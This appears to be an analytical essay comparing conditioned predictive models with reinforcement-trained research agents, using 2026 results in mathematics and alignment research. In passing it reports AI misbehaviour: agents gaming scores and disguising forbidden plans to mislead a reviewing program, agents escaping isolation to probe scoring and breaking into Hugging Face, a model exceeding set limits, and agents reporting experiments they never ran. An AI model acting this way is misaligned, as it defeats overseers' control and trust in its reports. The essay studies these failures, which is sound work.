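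P_α(x) = π₀(x)^α / Σ π₀(y)^α, summed over all responses y

Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution over each token separately, while the power distribution sharpens the distribution over whole responses, so the two can favor different responses. Suppose a response begins with A 60% of the time, followed by any of ten equally likely endings, and with B 40% of the time, followed by one certain ending. At a temperature of 0.25, the model starts with A 84% of the time. Under the power distribution with an α of 4, it starts with B 99.5% of the time, because B's single response has a probability of 40%, while each of A's has a probability of 6%.

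The power distribution is also a special case of the earlier formula, with r(x) = ln π₀(x) and β = 1/(α − 1). The reward is the model's own log-probability, so it adds no outside information, and mistakes to which the model already assigns high probability become more common.

Karan and Du's program is slow to sample from this distribution because it repeatedly rewrites parts of the response and decides whether to keep each change. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) reports better results from restarting where the model is most uncertain about the next token. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

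A later comparison is much less favorable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's method on three base models and also trained each model with GRPO. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
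| Qwen3, 8 billion | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |

Power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training. On the harder AIME problems, it did not consistently beat ordinary sampling, and its responses ended in repetition about twice as often. Zhang, Lu and colleagues limited every response to 8,192 tokens and used one set of sampler settings, so a longer search might do better. For now, it looks doubtful that sampling alone can replace training on hard problems.

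### Borrowing one word in twenty-five

Zhang, Lu and colleagues then tested how many of the trained model's token choices a base model needs to perform about as well. They ran the base and trained versions of the smaller Qwen3 model together. When the two had different first choices for the next token, they used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. On 120 AIME problems, this hybrid solved 18.4% on the first attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one.

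About a third of the gain came from a single word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin that way, with no further help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. This is conditioning in its simplest form, because the word moves the model towards a kind of document in which careful reasoning follows. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that traces such openings to the training data. If the documents with these openings came from other AI systems, which is quite possible for a model released in 2025, the reward led the model to predict an AI author.

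Zhang, Lu and colleagues found no simple description of the rest of the gain. The trained model wrote "Wait" before checking its work about 5.7 times per response. When they forced the base model to write "Wait" at places where the trained model tended to, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model had learned when to pause, which their fixed rules could not reproduce.

We can also estimate how far the hybrid moved from the base model. Its responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model supplied about 250 tokens per response. None of these was the base model's most likely token, so each had a probability of at most one half under the base model and added at least one bit, for a total of at least about 250 bits. Guaranteeing a correct answer to a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 tries takes only about 10 bits.

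So if the trained model is a conditioned predictor, its condition is far more specific than "the answer is correct". Much of the distance is probably due to style. Among the hybrid's successes on problems that the base model had failed, three-quarters of the visible replacements were ordinary changes of wording. A long text in any fixed style is hugely improbable in this sense, even if it isn't strange, so we can't compare the 250 bits directly with the probability floor. But they do mean that we can't tell from the reward alone which condition training has imposed.

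With many attempts, the hybrid did better than either of its parts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| 4 billion, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| 4 billion, hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| 8 billion, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| 8 billion, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
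| 8 billion, hybrid | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

The base models catch up here too, but only at 256 attempts. This may be partly because they guess more widely. In 16 attempts at a problem, the smaller base model averaged 9.4 different answers and the trained one 8.0. The smaller hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

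Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim that training created new lines of reasoning, but their result weakens the argument that, since the trained model's coverage is no wider, training added nothing useful. The trained model seems to make good decisions but lose variety, and pass@k for the trained model alone mixes the two effects. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters on problems with known answers, so they provide little evidence about how much the largest companies' training adds.

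### Information that no prompt contains

Reinforcement learning can also impose conditions that nobody could write down. For example, suppose a program accepts only one four-digit code, and the base model gives each possible code a probability of 1 in 10,000. After enough training on the program's responses, the model gives the right code every time. Formally, training has conditioned the model on the program accepting its answer. But a prompt could have done this only if the user already knew the code, while training required only a way to test guesses.

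Mathematics with a proof checker works similarly. A textbook from the year 4000, by contrast, is easy to describe but impossible to test against the world that supposedly produced it.

Tools make reinforcement learning differ more from conditioning. A predictor conditioned on a successful project will write that its experiment worked, but an agent that runs the experiment may find that it failed. The optimum for whole runs assumes training can adjust every part of a run, but an agent controls only its own words and actions. It has to learn from results it did not write, which can contain facts the base model lacks.

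AlphaGo Zero, described in Silver and colleagues' *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), learned by playing against itself. Yue and colleagues cite that paper as an example of the success that led people to expect language models trained with rewards to find new strategies. A network trained on human games and conditioned on winning would instead favor the moves that strong human players make. If people almost never consider the best move, the network will give it almost no probability, and sampling won't find it.

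The formula also applies to AlphaGo Zero, which is a problem for anyone who finds the equivalence reassuring. If π₀ is a player who moves at random and is rewarded for winning, the optimum is that random player conditioned on victory. If, for illustration, 10 of 250 legal moves are good at each of 100 turns, random play chooses a good move every time in about one game in 10¹⁴⁰. Nobody could find such a game by sampling, but training can reach that level of play in small steps, because each game gives a result and each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

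The finished player is not a prediction of random play in any useful sense. Likewise, a language model trained far enough from its starting point can satisfy the formula and still have little in common with the people who wrote its training data. In that case, the safety argument for conditioning no longer applies to the model.

Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why reinforcement learning had not repeated its success in Go with language models. The space of possible texts may be too large to explore well, and the training they studied involved no extended interaction with an environment. Go also has rules that settle who won, while most alignment research has no comparable way to judge success.

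### Prompting by trial and error

The comparison can also be used to argue against conditioning. Rubi Hudson, a co-author of the 2023 paper, defended the approach a year later in *The Case for Predictive Models*. A commenter called the safety proposal "extremely dubious", arguing mainly that conditioning is safer than training on human feedback only if users understand exactly which condition they have imposed. In the commenter's view, users who try prompts until the outputs look good, without knowing why, are doing reinforcement learning again.

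Both searches select for whatever looks good to the person judging, but they differ greatly in strength. Keeping the best of n outputs makes any kind of output at most n times as likely. If one candidate in 10,000 comes from a predicted manipulative AI, a user who tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the best result has at most a 10% chance of choosing such a candidate.

A reward with a weak penalty has no such limit. Suppose honest experts earn a reward of 0.9, while a manipulative AI earns 1.0 because reviewers find it slightly more impressive. The AI starts out 10,000 times less likely than the experts, and we ignore all other authors.

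| β | Factor by which the AI gains on the experts | Probability of the AI at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 69% |

A small reward advantage is enough to push the model below the probability floor, and the reward curve would show only an improvement. Someone searching by hand would need tens of thousands of attempts to do comparable damage.

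Users can also limit the search by fixing the list of conditions in advance. Hubinger and colleagues' stopping rule is itself a mild form of trial and error. With a list of ten conditions, it can make a manipulative output at most ten times as likely as picking a condition from the list at random would. The danger grows when users keep rewriting prompts in response to the scores, because they lose count of how much selection they have applied and may end up with a wording whose effect nobody can explain.

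The objection is stronger on whether users can understand a condition at all. Few people would have guessed that "Alright" produces a third of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright, I", which is closer to the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy only to 11.6%, though a difference that small could be noise. Adding the forced "Wait" after "Alright" reduced accuracy to 0.3%. If the effects of single words are this hard to predict, a user who writes several pages about a research world can't be confident about what the model infers from them. For this reason, the commenter thought prompts that people can understand were quite unlikely to compete with training.

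They also argued that relying on conditioning would mean waiting for bigger models. If a trained GPT-6 could speed up safety research tenfold, a model that people only prompted might not be as useful until GPT-8, which would be more dangerous because it would be smarter. Hudson replied that the bigger models are coming anyway, and that training on human feedback also becomes riskier as models get better at deceiving their trainers.

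The AIME results give a rough estimate of what a base model needs to match one trained with reinforcement learning. At one attempt per problem, the trained model with 4 billion parameters and the base model with 8 billion both solved 19.8% of the problems, so the base model needed to be twice as large. The 4-billion-parameter base model could also match its trained counterpart with about four attempts per problem, provided that something could pick out the right answer.

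## Do directly trained agents already produce the research this method was meant to supply?

Competition problems have known answers, but conditioning was meant to produce research that nobody had done. By late 2026, directly trained agents were producing some research of that kind. These agents are models trained by reinforcement learning to succeed at tasks, usually with tools and over many steps. They did best when a program could check or score the result, and mostly failed on open-ended questions where experts had to judge the answer.

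### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. It sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

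International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (a well-known problem in theoretical computer science) and a claimed solution to the free group factor problem, which has been open since the 1940s. A problem that has been open for eighty years may still be within the max-human limit, since no ideal team may ever have spent five undisturbed years on it. But to get either proof from a predictor in 2023, a user would have had to describe a very unlikely world.

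Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a reliable success rate. The model may have solved more than 372 problems, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. Retraction Watch reports in *‘Give this paper a good review’* that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. The company also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expects people to find more errors.

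Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, a computer can check about 156 of them, and the other 216 depend on human readers, who may struggle to understand them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

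A Lean proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that the key step in an earlier result by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". The question in the knowledge-graph experiments specified which facts to combine, but Astra had to find the combination itself, which is a real advance even if it isn't a new theory.

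Epoch AI's list of 68 Erdős problems provides the best outside evidence that the October release contains important mathematics. Thomas Bloom chose the problems in August, so OpenAI couldn't have picked them to suit its results. Many of the solutions found since then came from the release.

### What a solution costs

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a clearer idea of reliability because it reports failures too. In Epoch AI's own experiments, five models each got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access, but they could run code and search an offline collection of mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

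Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and counted five solved problems in all.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

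The individual successes were cheap, but nobody knew beforehand which problems would be cheap to solve. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 per solved problem, because 172 attempts at the other 63 problems produced nothing.

Requiring proofs in Lean lowers these scores. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the prose version could cite. An agent could therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money before a computer could check it.

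### Alignment failures with a score

Hubinger and colleagues hoped to use conditioning mainly for alignment research, not mathematics. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on a part of that field where progress is easy to measure. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior with existing benchmarks, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find ways to train small open models to behave better.

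Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a shared survey of the literature, wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any result, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and posted its score where the others could see it. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

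closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% would close half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so their score was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. A separate program rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

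The methods worked on all ten failures. They also improved behavior on a benchmark the agents never saw and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of search, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the graphics processors, while one researcher's idea cost up to $1,200.

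The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a fair one. The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than these 28.

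In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave some agents one of the human ideas as a starting point. These agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This counts somewhat against combining the two approaches by having a predictor that imitates an excellent research group suggest directions for agents to pursue. If real researchers' ideas don't help on such tasks, predicted ones probably won't either. Ideas may matter more when agents can't use a benchmark to see which direction is working.

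The agents' own ideas were rarely original. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that builds on a paper from 2023. When a second model rejected proposals it considered too familiar, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. But in a later test of the models' behavior in conversation, the more novel method did worse at reducing flattery. The same procedure produced a much better method for reducing power seeking.

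The most striking result came from a much larger model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the released version's 72%. Hubinger and colleagues wanted something similar from conditioning, with one generation of models helping to align the next. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit, and nobody measured failures outside the ten.

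*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that even if no AI sabotages the work, automated alignment research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that the next model was safe when it wasn't. Benchmarks give little protection, because the most important alignment questions are hard to turn into benchmarks. Conditioning has the same weakness, since a predicted researcher could share the field's blind spots.

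### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a benchmark. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, were given the central questions of two papers that were under review at a leading AI conference but not yet public. One paper was about the personalities that language models can adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model fees and access to graphics processors. Some of the original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

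They rejected both, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question in advance, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the human authors'.

The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those hypotheses. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when the tests failed, and wrote up the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called it "a huge leap" to go from a few unsuccessful signals to the claim that no useful signal exists. Both agents finished with more than half of their money unspent.

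The agents could also ask other AI systems for reviews, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. A good predictor might help here by predicting how a particular expert would rank the faults, and the user could check the ranking against that expert's real reviews.

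Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had themselves already answered the same questions in their own way. Stronger models were available by the end of the year, but a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the choice of model or software is a less likely explanation for the failures.

A newer test, "Into the Unknown", includes GPT-6 Astra. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) reports that nine agents worked on open questions from US national laboratories and submitted 135 papers. Astra did best, but no paper met all of the experts' requirements. About 84% of the papers (114) failed an integrity check, and several agents reported experiments they had not run. Le Fil IA's article is itself an AI-written summary of a report in The Decoder, published without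 human review, so the details deserve some caution. The report of invented experiments also differs from the findings of Kirgis and colleagues, who searched their agents' logs and found none.

Large groups of agents have a similar weakness. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 human laboratories set the topics and budgets for 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models. The agents chose their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and criticised one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

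The agents produced 936 studies, which the researchers compared blind with recent human papers. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of them contained a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. GPT-5's forecasts of AI papers for a simulated year also became repetitive, so the lack of novelty doesn't seem to be limited to agents.

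OpenAI's own claim about research agents is fairly modest. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a step towards its aim, stated in *Research acceleration* (2026), of building an automated AI researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the term means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what needs doing. The company's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work it gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

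*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November statement that agents now finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. The agents did best at monitoring training runs and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. These are the company's figures for its own tasks, and finishing fewer than half of tasks this short is far from producing five years of an ideal team's work.

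### The missing comparison

None of these results came from a base model with only a prompt, and there is little sign that anyone has seriously tried to get one that way. Kirgis and colleagues list 15 earlier tests and demonstrations of AI doing AI research, all of which used agents or automated searches rather than a base model conditioned on an imagined research world. One practical obstacle is that companies generally don't offer the base versions of their strongest models to the public. The lack of results is therefore weak evidence that conditioning fails, but its supporters have no achievement to compare with the agents'.

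| | Conditioned predictor | Directly trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of research | No comparable result | Solutions to open problems in mathematics; poor judgment on open-ended questions |
| Main cost | Reading many candidates | Failed attempts and experiments |
| Checking | Easy for formal proofs, hard for prose | The same, but agents can also run experiments |
| Origin of the text | An imagined author that the user has to infer | A known system, often with a log, but with uncertain aims |

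Conditioning a predictor and using a directly trained agent differ less in cost than they seem to. Generating text from a prompt is cheap, but someone has to find the good output. In the earlier example with 300 persuasive solutions and three reviewers in turn, the reviewers read about 339 papers between them. At two hours per paper and $150 an hour, that is about $100,000 for roughly three true solutions, and the reviewers still couldn't exclude the hidden AI. Users of agents that write long arguments in prose face similar review costs. The proof checker made the Erdős attempts cheap to judge, and a predictor could use the same checker.

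A fair test of conditioning against direct training would be quite easy to set up in mathematics. Someone with access to both versions of a model could give the base version and the trained version the same open problems and the same budget, and accept only proofs that pass in Lean. Supporters of conditioning could prompt the base version with any heading, date or imagined author they liked. It would probably do badly, because one mistake makes a Lean proof fail and a model that only continues a document doesn't receive the checker's error messages. The most useful case to test may be an intermediate one, in which users feed those messages back to the base version. That would make it an agent, but without the reward-based training that worries supporters of conditioning.

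Supporters of conditioning hoped that a human's aims would shape the research, but a user can only infer whether they did, and that inference becomes less reliable as the condition becomes less likely. With a directly trained agent, the user knows that an AI wrote the text and can often see what it did. Epoch AI publishes some transcripts of its runs, and Kirgis and colleagues used their logs to find where the agents gave up too early. But these records aren't enough to establish what an agent was trying to achieve.

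Sometimes even the steps are unclear. In October, OpenAI published summaries of some of its model's mathematical reasoning without naming the model. It also left out the prompts, according to a Scientific American report cited by International Business Times Australia. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* notes that an advisory panel of mathematicians had asked companies to disclose both. Information Age reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem themselves, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas for its result. OpenAI denies this.

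### What direct training can cost

Agents trained to get good scores sometimes pursue them in ways their developers didn't intend. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) in their alignment experiments. Most of it was harmless, with 26 agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. But eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals, for example by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method.

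More serious cases occurred outside alignment research. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

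The predictive method was meant to avoid this. A model that only writes text can't break into a company, and training on prediction gives it no scoring program to investigate. But a user could still do great damage by carrying out a plan the model wrote while predicting a malign author. Some of the safety also comes from the model having no tools, which means it can't run experiments either.

### Scientist AI

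Scientist AI is the current programme closest in aim to conditioning. Its developers, like the supporters of conditioning, want help with research from a system that has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. He and his colleagues set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

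Their system would have one part that proposes theories that could explain the available observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both are supposed to track uncertainty, so that when several theories fit the evidence, the answer reflects all of them instead of the most convenient one.

Given a document that claims to solve alignment, a conditioned predictor continues it as its likely author would, whether that author is right, mistaken or lying. A Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that the claim is true and consider possible explanations for it, including honest error and deliberate deception. The user wouldn't need to describe the year 4000, because the question is about a claim in our own world, and wouldn't have to rely on an imagined author being trustworthy.

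This would avoid the probability floor, but it brings back the camera problem. A system can explain its training data very well without its stated probabilities matching what is true. Developers can check the probabilities on questions with known answers, but on a question nobody can answer, such as whether a new alignment method will still work on a much more capable model, they would have to trust that the system answers the same way.

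Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Judging an action that an agent has proposed takes much less originality than proving a theorem or writing the textbook from the year 4000. The 2025 paper is a proposal and contains no research results to compare with those of directly trained agents.
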